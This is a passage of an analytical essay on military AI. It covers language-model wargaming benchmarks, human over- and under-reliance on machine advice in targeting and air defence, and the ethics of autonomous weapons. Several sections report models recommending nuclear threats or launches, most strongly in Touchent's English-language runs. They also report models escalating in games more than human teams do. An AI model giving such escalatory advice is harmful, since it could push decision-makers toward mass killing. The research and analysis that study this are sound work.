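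*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions instead of a continuing game. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and put them to eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

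These figures look far more reassuring than Payne's, partly because they count single answers while Payne's count whole games. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average. If each player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon every turn, at least one would do so in about 48% of games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules and scenarios of Payne's games and from each side responding to the other's escalation. A low rate of nuclear use in single answers is therefore weak evidence that a model would avoid using nuclear weapons throughout a long crisis.

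Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all eight models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the country was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser should take them into account. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

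### The same crisis in different words

Jensen and colleagues asked the models every question five times, changing only the order of the options. The models chose the same option all five times for 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The 43% may be less worrying than it sounds. If a model gave its usual answer 84% of the time on every question, all five answers would agree in only about 42% of cases. That level of consistency might be acceptable in an adviser on many subjects. The larger concern is how far apart the answers are, because a leader who asks once can't know whether a recommended nuclear threat is the model's usual answer or an exception. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether officials would be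 more consistent.

Real advisers write their own recommendations instead of choosing from a list. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models do the same in a version of the Taiwan Strait game. They collected 20 answers at a time and scored how much the answers differed in meaning, with 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words in a text with synonyms typically produced a score of 0.08, while changing its meaning produced 0.37. All five models gave answers that differed in substance, by much more than synonyms or a new word order would explain.

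Models vary their answers partly because they choose words with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. Shrivastava and colleagues set it to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than randomness did at a normal temperature. A model set to a low temperature can therefore seem reliable to an officer who repeats a question word for word and gets the same answer, but give different advice to a colleague who phrases the question differently.

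The language of the prompt can have an even larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country on whether to launch a nuclear attack on an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the country was already winning, and so didn't need to attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of 30 English runs and none of 30 Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it recommended launching in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Five other models recommended launching in most or all runs, whatever the language.

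Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims, and that reasoning in Japanese brings those associations into the decision. His evidence is that the same English prompt produced launches in 37% of runs when the model was told to reason in Japanese, and in 93% when it was told to reason in English. But with no instruction about language, the English prompt had produced launches in only 40% of runs. Telling the model to reason in English, which it presumably would have done anyway, more than doubled the rate.

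### Do the games exaggerate the danger?

In Payne's game, the side that chooses the more severe action each turn gains ground in proportion to the gap in severity, and a side that gains enough ground wins. A concession therefore loses ground, and the game can't end in a settlement acceptable to both sides, so it isn't surprising that no model ever made a concession. Touchent's game favors escalation even more strongly, because launching guarantees victory without any penalty and the prompt includes a statement that the model's leaders expect to win.

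The rules can't be the whole explanation, though. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of Payne's game without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, the models weren't given the escalation score, and disarming improved a country's political stability, yet every model built up its forces. Strategists have also long argued that real crises favour the side more willing to escalate. If they are right, a game without that incentive would make escalation less rewarding than it is in reality.

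Elbaum and Panter raise a different objection, that careless prompts produce much of the escalation. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Lowering the model's temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature.

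Their results show that users have some control over a model's behaviour, at least in this case. But a prompt that favours restraint will produce more of it whether or not restraint is wise. That restraint could prevent a war with a frightened opponent, but it could also invite an attack from one who is testing for weakness. The hardest part of the leaders' job is working out which kind of opponent they face, and whoever writes the prompt will have partly answered that question for them. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the experiment didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, so it can't show whether the calmer advice was better.

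People escalate in games too. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, even human teams that began with de-escalation went on to choose aggressive actions 65% of the time. The fair comparison for the models is with officials playing the same game, because players risk nothing, whereas leaders in real crises feared for their countries and their own lives. Payne instead compares the models' use of nuclear weapons with the record of real leaders, none of whom has used one in a crisis between great powers in more than 80 years. Rivera and colleagues report that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models in their study, but the games were not identical.

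The comparison with human teams gives some support to the claim that models are more aggressive. After a de-escalating first move, GPT-4o turned aggressive 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the human teams. GPT-4 did so 73% of the time, and its difference from the human teams could be due to chance. The comparison covers only models from 2024 in a single scenario, and it can't be extended to the models in Payne's games, which behaved very differently even from one another.

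### What a crisis staff could use

A simulation can be useful even if it doesn't predict what will happen. Suppose military staff planning a blockade have a language model play the opponent in 100 games, and in seven of them it lays mines in a strait that the plan depends on. That doesn't mean the real opponent has a 7% chance of laying mines, since rewording the prompt could change the figure. But the staff can now check whether the plan would still work if the strait were mined, and that check doesn't depend on how the idea arose. Human players would probably bring more insight to the role, but they couldn't play 100 games overnight.

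The main danger in this use is that the model may show its own habits instead of those of the leader it represents. The advisers in the 2024 experiments behaved much the same whether the prompt called them pacifists or sociopaths. Newer models respond to the country they represent, as the answers for China and North Korea show, but in Payne's games each model kept its characteristic style whichever side it played. A staff that used one model for both Moscow and Beijing might be rehearsing against the same opponent twice. It would help to use several models and to have specialists on the country read the games and reject moves that its leaders would never make.

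Staff can also use models to challenge a plan. They could ask one how the opponent might misread each step, for example by taking a pause for negotiation as a loss of nerve, as Claude did with GPT-5.2. Officers can ignore a poor explanation, just as they can ignore a poor result from Thunderforge's search for weaknesses in plans. To test a model's recommendation, they could ask the same question in several wordings and, where staff can read the answers, several languages. Advice that changes from a protest to a nuclear threat is unreliable, but consistent advice could still be wrong, because every version may share the same mistaken assumption.

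Many of these experiments also use fixed menus that omit the options a leader may need most. Jensen and colleagues note that their models could not request more information or consult an ally. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. In 1983, Petrov doubted the report itself. A staff could rehearse that too, by slipping false alarms into its exercises without warning and recording whether the officers, or the software advising them, flag the alarms as possibly false.

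## Do users trust machine advice too much or too little?

Petrov was right to doubt the satellites, but an officer who ignores an accurate warning can do as much harm as one who believes a false one. Whether someone relies on a machine too much or too little depends on how often the machine is right, so researchers can't detect automation bias or algorithm aversion just by counting how often people follow its advice.

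### How to measure reliance

To measure trust, researchers often have a person answer a question, show them the machine's advice and let them answer again. If the advice matches the first answer, the second reveals little, because the person may have ignored the advice. Researchers therefore count how often people switch when the advice differs from their first answer, separately for correct and incorrect advice.

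For example, two officers might each classify vehicles as friendly or hostile. In 20 cases the software contradicts the officer's first answer, and it is right in 10 of them.

| | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Officer B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

Both officers accepted half of the advice. Officer A gained a great deal from it, while Officer B got ten answers right, the same number as before seeing the advice.

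Accepting every recommendation a machine makes can be the right policy. If an officer and the software disagreed 20 times, the software was right 18 times, and the officer had no way to spot its two errors, the officer would do best to accept all 20. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the real example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

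The right level of reliance also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly approving a strike is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one, an officer should approve only when at least 90% sure that the strike is justified. For a missile-defence crew that considers a missed missile nine times as bad as a mistaken launch, firing makes sense whenever the chance that the missile is real is above 10%.

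How much people say they trust a machine is a poor guide to how they act on its advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which about 300 people used a simulated AI to predict which university students would drop out. The correlation between the trust people reported and how often they agreed with the AI was 0.25. This limits what can be learned from surveys such as the one in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which examined what shapes trust in AI among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Such a survey can identify the features officers want in a system, but it can't show whether they would catch its mistakes.

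### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn measured behaviour directly by giving an aircraft-identification test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

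Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by checking the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with time limits of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

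In the nine-country study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it, those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. The paper compares this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. The result for the most knowledgeable group rests largely on self-reported experience, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

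In the West Point study, 236 cadets took the test in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include the rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, don't overlap.

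The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also probably had more chances to be misled, because bad advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right.

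The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it had a statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for which group a person was in. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality, in having been selected by West Point and in when they were surveyed. The public took the test in 2022, and many people had used a chatbot by 2025.

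Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, and it made little difference whether the source was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, and it was sensible given the information the cadets had. In this experiment, however, the description had no connection with accuracy, because the researchers had randomised which advice was correct. Officers who respond to claims about testing are therefore well calibrated only to the extent that those claims are true.

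The study also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Those figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues counted people as averse if they received correct advice and didn't change their answer, and the totals suggest that this includes people whose first answer was already right. Cadets received AI advice in 516 easier rounds, and it would have been correct in about 258, of which the study counts 229 as aversion. If cadets were right as often as in practice, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 59. The researchers also caution that people may have kept their answers because they were confident, not because they distrusted the machine. The experiment is much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

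### The Israeli targeting experiments

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, comes closer to the decisions that officers make in war. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the central question is whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from an AI, because it seems objective and efficient, or to intelligence from human analysts.

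Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that study participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this as strong evidence of algorithmic aversion and adds that features explaining the AI's output also led to more thoughtful evaluations. Neither account gives the size of the gap, so it's unclear how many strikes the aversion would have stopped.

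This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers treat a computer's output as more authoritative than a colleague's. But if the analysts were more accurate than the machine, preferring them was reasonable and not a sign of aversion to machines. The comparison also doesn't rule out that participants trusted both sources too much. Someone who approves 95% of the bad targets an analyst recommends and 90% of those a machine recommends prefers the analyst, but still approves nearly all the bad targets from both.

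The effect of collateral damage may have arisen because participants wanted more certainty when more lives were at stake, not because they trusted the machine less. An officer might believe that analysts are right 92% of the time and the software 85%. If a wrongful strike is three times as bad as a missed one, the officer needs to be 75% sure and will accept both sources. If it is nine times as bad, the officer needs to be 90% sure and will accept only the analysts, even though the officer's opinion of the software has not changed. Testing this explanation would require asking participants how accurate they thought each source was.

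### Failures in the field

Some of the best-known evidence of people trusting a military machine too much comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have corrected the classification as the jet's path changed. On 2 April, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

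The Tornado case involves more than automation bias. The inquiry also blamed overly broad rules for what counted as a missile and a fault in the signal that should have identified the jet as friendly. The crew did roughly what they had been trained to do, and they had reason to fear that hesitating could kill them. Kahn and colleagues argue that when an army instructs people to trust a system more than it deserves, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's psychology.

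Trusting a machine too little can be even deadlier than trusting it too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The US investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

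Recent accounts mostly describe people trusting machine advice too much, like Manson's artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept". Manson also told GZERO Media that the pace of targeting is eroding people's ability to cross-check targets. Critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza also fit this pattern, but Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

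These cases can't show whether too much trust or too little is more common. A mistaken strike kills people and sometimes leads to an inquiry. When an officer wrongly dismisses a valid target, usually nothing visible happens and nobody investigates, so algorithm aversion would be hard to find in the public record even if it were widespread.

### Why the findings might differ

The experiments and the field cases may both be accurate, because they describe people in very different conditions. The following explanations are conjectures, because no experiment has yet tested them against each other in real operations.

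One difference is that the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a targeter may use the same system for months. The survey's AI gave wrong advice about half the time, but if a targeter's system is usually right, checking it will seem less and less worthwhile. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An experiment that follows people only through their first dozen decisions could record initial scepticism like that of Manson's targeter but miss what came later.

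Workload may have a similar effect. The Army aviators in the flight simulator followed prompts more often when they were busier. But cadets had only seconds for each aircraft and still resisted most of the bad advice, so a short deadline doesn't necessarily produce automation bias. Long hours and a quota could matter more. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior official says that pressure to find more targets grows as a conflict goes on, because forces work through their original list. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that Israel used AI there more for speed than for accuracy. An officer under such pressure may doubt the software and still approve its targets because commanders want more of them. Those approvals would look like automation bias, but better-calibrated trust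 wouldn't prevent them.

Accountability and personal danger could each affect whether people follow a machine's advice. Survey respondents face neither, but on operations, an officer who expects blame for civilian deaths has a reason to refuse a doubtful strike, which fits the Israeli results. A Patriot crew that expects to die if it ignores a real missile has a reason to fire. These different risks could explain both decisions even if the officer and the crew trusted their machines equally.

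Experience is the least settled of these explanations. If the curve in the nine-country study applies to soldiers, giving everyone in an army a short introduction to AI could move people from slight aversion to the level of experience where automation bias is worst. But the West Point comparison found no significant effect of AI knowledge, so the curve may not hold for cadets, or the sample may have been too small to show it.

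The number of recommendations also matters, because officers can be more sceptical of each one and still approve far more strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the analysts' targets, there would be 80 strikes a year. If aversion to the software led them to approve only 40% of its targets, there would still be 7,300.

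### Do explanations help?

The Israeli study is encouraging about explanations, because officers who can see the intelligence behind a recommendation can check it. But Spillner and colleagues summarise other studies with mixed results. Explanations improved people's judgement of when to trust an AI in some studies, made no difference in others, and led people to accept more wrong advice in still others. In their own experiment, explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

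An explanation can mislead because it often comes from the same data as the mistake. Software might recommend a strike on a car because the car stopped at a weapons store three times. If the software has confused two similar cars, mentioning the stops makes the recommendation more convincing but not more accurate. The officer reviewing the recommendation needs evidence the software didn't use, such as a source who knows where the car's owner was at those times.

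A rise in acceptance is therefore not enough to show that an explanation works. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, of which 90 are valid. Without explanations, reviewers accept 60% of the valid targets and 20% of the invalid ones, or 54 valid and two invalid. With explanations, they accept 80% and 40%, or 72 valid and four invalid. That is 18 more valid targets and two more wrongful strikes, so the explanations do more harm than good if a wrongful strike is over nine times as bad as a missed target. Explanations that only reduce aversion to machine advice will tend to raise both acceptance rates, while those that help people tell good advice from bad should raise the rate for valid targets without raising the rate for invalid ones.

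### Deciding before seeing the advice

Talbert proposes hiding the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgement. The proposal rests on the plausible idea that people who have already committed to an answer will think harder before giving it up. Some earlier studies supported this idea. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which people who answered first were less likely to accept wrong advice, and another in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often.

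Their own experiment found the reverse. All participants saw the same 15 students, and the AI's predictions were wrong for four. People who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's prediction followed its wrong predictions significantly more often than those who saw it immediately. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of making a first choice left people more open to advice. The participants were civilians making imaginary decisions with nothing at stake, so the finding may not carry over to intelligence analysts. It is still a good reason to test Talbert's safeguard before making it compulsory.

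The result also matters for interpreting the aircraft experiments, because cadets always answered before seeing the advice, whereas users of targeting software often see its recommendation first. Even with the same cadets, the rate for a system like Maven could therefore be higher or lower than 8.3%.

### Training and planted errors

Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to manage automation bias because, unlike most companies, they can control how their users train and work. The West Point results are consistent with that, but the Patriot crews also had rigorous training, and it taught them to trust the system. Good training would have to show people where a particular system fails, preferably by letting them use it on cases it gets wrong.

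An officer can match his or her trust to a system's accuracy only if somebody has measured that accuracy and knows where the system fails. Before the Pentagon moved to replace Claude, an Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company's chief worry was that it hadn't validated the model for compiling target lists. A former military official quoted in the same article described learning about these tools as "almost becoming a journey of discovery for the government".

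Supervisors could also plant known errors among the recommendations to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do something similar by showing security staff X-ray images of fictional weapons. A supervisor could add 20 false targets to a day's recommendations. If reviewers caught 12 of them, or 60%, and also rejected 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which about 20 got through. The commander could not get this estimate by counting approvals. Reviewers who know that some targets are false also have a reason to keep checking.

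If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Planted targets also take up time that reviewers need for real targets, and a fake that reviewers missed would be disastrous if it reached a weapon. It would be safer to start in exercises, or in a copy of the system disconnected from live operations. None of the experiments on military users described here tested this remedy.

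### Loss of skill and narrower opinion

All these remedies work only if the reviewer knows enough to recognise a mistake. Analysts develop that ability by doing the work themselves, and they lose that practice when software does it for them. Experienced staff might supervise the software well for years, while their replacements might never learn to recognise its mistakes. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising its forces, warned that people who use AI more will use their brains differently and must stay able to critique what it shows them. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring such effects in its own users.

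Much of the research behind this concern is about general use of language models. According to Washington Technology, researchers at the Wharton business school reported in January 2026 that users spent less and less time scrutinising a model's answers, a pattern they call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper the following month found that talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. These studies suggest that people stop exercising their judgement when a model is available. An army could regularly test analysts without the software and compare their scores over time to see whether they also lose the ability to judge for themselves.

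Heavy use of the same model may also make people think alike. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on the subject, told Washington Technology that models favour orderly, step-by-step reasoning. He worries that this discourages experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. He also notes that text written with a model hides clues about its author. A commander who knows that an analyst is habitually cautious can treat that analyst's "probably" as a stronger claim, but can't do this if a model chose the word.

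A team can get worse in this way even as each member improves. Suppose five analysts work independently and each is right 70% of the time. A majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time, because they rarely make the same mistake. If they all adopt the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, each analyst does better, but the team's accuracy falls to 80%. The best arrangement would be for only one analyst to use the model. If the model's mistakes are independent of the other analysts' mistakes, the majority is then right about 86% of the time, but four people still have to do the reading that the software was meant to reduce.

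## What would be lost or gained if the machine decided alone?

If human reviewers rarely catch a machine's mistakes, an army could give the reviewers more time and better training, or it could remove them and let the machine decide alone. Navies can already do the second when they shoot down missiles. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* cites the Aegis system, which the Vincennes carried in 1988, as a defensive weapon that can operate fully autonomously on its "auto special" setting.

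### The case for letting the machine decide

Suppose a missile flying at 700 metres per second appears on a ship's radar 20 kilometres away. It will hit in about 29 seconds. If the radar needs five seconds to work out the missile's path, and the ship must launch an interceptor at least ten seconds before impact, the crew has about 14 seconds to decide. If three missiles arrive together, the crew has less than five seconds for each, so an officer who had to approve every launch would delay the response and have hardly any time to think.

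The captain still decides, but does so earlier, by choosing when to switch on the automatic setting and considering who else might be flying nearby. The human rights lawyer Heyns calls this human control from the "wider loop" in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). An operator who sends a weapon only where there are no civilians has already distinguished civilians from fighters.

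Links to commanders also fail. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) opposes autonomous weapons but sets out much of the military case for them. An enemy can jam communications, and terrain or the atmosphere can interrupt them. If every robot needs permission to fire, cutting the link could disable the whole force. Sparrow also expects competition to push armies towards autonomy, because weapons that wait for a human would be at a disadvantage against those that don't.

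People also tire and panic. Heyns, who opposes full autonomy too, gives the example of a soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter and shoots out of fear. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. But that depends on how the robot is programmed, and an army that didn't want to lose expensive robots could program them to shoot first.

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that a person who can't keep up makes the whole system worse. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They hide the ones they miss, so their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise similarly, by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the software or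 changing its settings without permission. They conclude that lethal systems without human intervention are probably inevitable.

Hill and Gerras's argument is an untested prediction, and it assumes that nobody can slow the pace at which decisions must be made. That is true in missile defence, because the enemy sets the pace. But they also quote officers who used Lavender in Gaza, where the pace depended largely on how many targets Israel's own commanders wanted.

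The fact that human review catches no errors is also a weak reason to abolish it. If software is wrong about ten of 100 targets and an officer approves all 100, removing the officer saves time but still leaves ten wrongful strikes. An officer with enough time to catch six of the errors would reduce that to four.

### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction is filling in missing information, and judgement is deciding how much each outcome matters. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella. Two people with the same forecast can sensibly choose differently if they weigh those inconveniences differently,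 just as a missile-defence crew can sensibly act on weaker evidence than an officer approving a strike.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Each new prediction requires somebody to decide what to do about it. A person can sometimes settle this in advance, by defining exactly when the machine should act, and one human judgement then covers many cases. Whether this works depends on the task:

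| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines do better, as in logistics | Automation is risky, and can hit the wrong targets |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines should work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

The argument that software only supplies predictions dates from before language models began recommending blockades and air strikes. It is no longer true, because such a recommendation already includes a view of which outcomes matter. A narrower version of the argument still holds. Those priorities came from the training data, the developer or whoever wrote the prompt, and more data can't show that a government ought to pursue them.

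Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, go further and claim that nobody can codify practical judgement. They reason that programmers would probably have done it already if it were possible. That inference is hasty, because neural networks learn many distinctions that nobody can write down as rules. They also argue, more convincingly, that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss a reason to spare him, because no training data could cover every factor that might matter.

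### Would a copy of the commander be enough?

A machine that faithfully copied a commander would seem to answer Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because it would supply the commander's judgement as well as the prediction. It might be good enough for routine decisions. If the commander's priorities are stable and well recorded, it could apply them to hundreds of similar cases without tiring.

New situations are harder for a machine that copies a commander's decisions. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, of which 980 resemble cases in the commander's record and 20 don't. If it matches the commander in 95% of the familiar cases and half of the new ones, its overall match rate is 94.1%. Despite that high rate, it fails to match in half of the new cases, where the commander's judgement is most needed. The machine could refer unfamiliar cases to the commander, but only if it could detect that they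 were unfamiliar.

A commander's values can also change. One who accepted a high risk to civilians at the start of a war may reject it after a strike kills children, or after the government opens peace talks. Heyns points out that the military value of a target also changes constantly during a conflict. The copy keeps applying the old judgement until the commander forms a new one and somebody updates the copy. This consistency can sometimes be an advantage, since a copy made in peacetime would not be affected by the commander's anger after an ambush. But somebody still has to decide whether the commander's judgement changed because he learned something or because he was angry.

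Even if a machine always chose as the commander would, he could not fully answer for its choices. Suppose it orders a strike that kills a family, and the commander agrees that he would have ordered it too. He can explain his general priorities, but he can't say what convinced him in this case or what doubts he set aside, because he never considered it. Predicting his decision accurately also doesn't give the machine the right to make it. But a machine that closely matches his decisions does make delegation fairer to him, because he has a better idea of what he is authorising.

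### Who answers for a wrongful death?

According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a dilemma in 2004 in which people must either accept that learning machines will do things for which nobody is responsible, or give up the machines' benefits. This lack of a responsible person is known as the responsibility gap.

Sparrow applied the idea to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame:

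- The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they can't predict everything that a machine capable of learning will do.
- The commanding officer sent the aircraft but didn't control its choice of target.
- The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make their own choices but can't bear full responsibility for them. He argues that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so using these weapons wrongs either the victims or an officer who takes the blame unfairly.

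Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that the officer controls whether people are put at risk. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if the person gave an order and would not occur otherwise. Suppose a drone attacks protected people on 2% of its missions. The officer can't control whether today's mission is one of those, but can control whether people face the 2% risk, because the drone flies only if ordered. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly argues that whoever starts the machine makes the last human decision that leads to the harm.

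This reply works best when the officer knows the risk. Himmelreich sets aside the question of knowledge, but if testers had put the risk at 0.1%, much of the responsibility would seem to belong to the testers. He also accepts that being responsible may mean owing an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without deserving blame, which is less than Sparrow wants for a war crime.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that armies already use the chain of command to hold people responsible for things they didn't directly control. Kahn expects armies to write rules for accidents with autonomous systems, similar to the rules for ships that run aground. In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Patrick Taylor Smith (2022) proposes dividing accountability according to what is fair and effective, without trying to trace each death to one person's moral fault.

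Rules can solve only part of the problem. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four gaps: nobody deserves the blame, nobody can explain the decision, the public gets no explanation, or nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. An army can name an officer who must explain every strike, but naming him doesn't make him able to prevent a bad one.

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't close the responsibility gap either. People approved the attack on the school in Minab, yet responsibility was spread across an old database, rushed staff and software that some of them trusted to find errors. Sparrow notes that the problem arises whenever a pilot relies on a computer to identify a target.

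The argument is also hard to accept as grounds for an absolute ban. Suppose human crews wrongly kill 20 people and somebody can be blamed each time, while machines doing the same job wrongly kill five and nobody can be blamed. Sparrow's principle favours the human crews. He could reply that armies behave worse when nobody fears prosecution, but over a long enough period that effect should show up in the number of deaths.

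### Does it matter what makes the decision to kill?

Some critics object to machines killing people, however accurate the machines are, because they think it violates human dignity. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) separates two versions of this argument. The first is that nobody should treat people as mere objects in a calculation. The second is that a decision to take away someone's basic rights must come from a human who has thought about it and can answer for it.

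Heyns would forbid full autonomy even if machines became better than people at targeting and could save many lives, so no test result could answer his objection. His position would also require using human crews even if they would kill 20 civilians where machines would kill ten.

In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker challenges the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. He finds no convincing account of how they undermine a person's worth in a way that other weapons don't. An artillery crew also kills people it has never seen or considered individually. Many drones will probably have both an autonomous and a remote-controlled mode, so outsiders often won't know whether a machine made the decision. Baker concedes that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, but thinks it is an awkward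 basis for regulating war. His point that dignity is a fairly recent moral idea is weaker, because being recent doesn't make an idea false.

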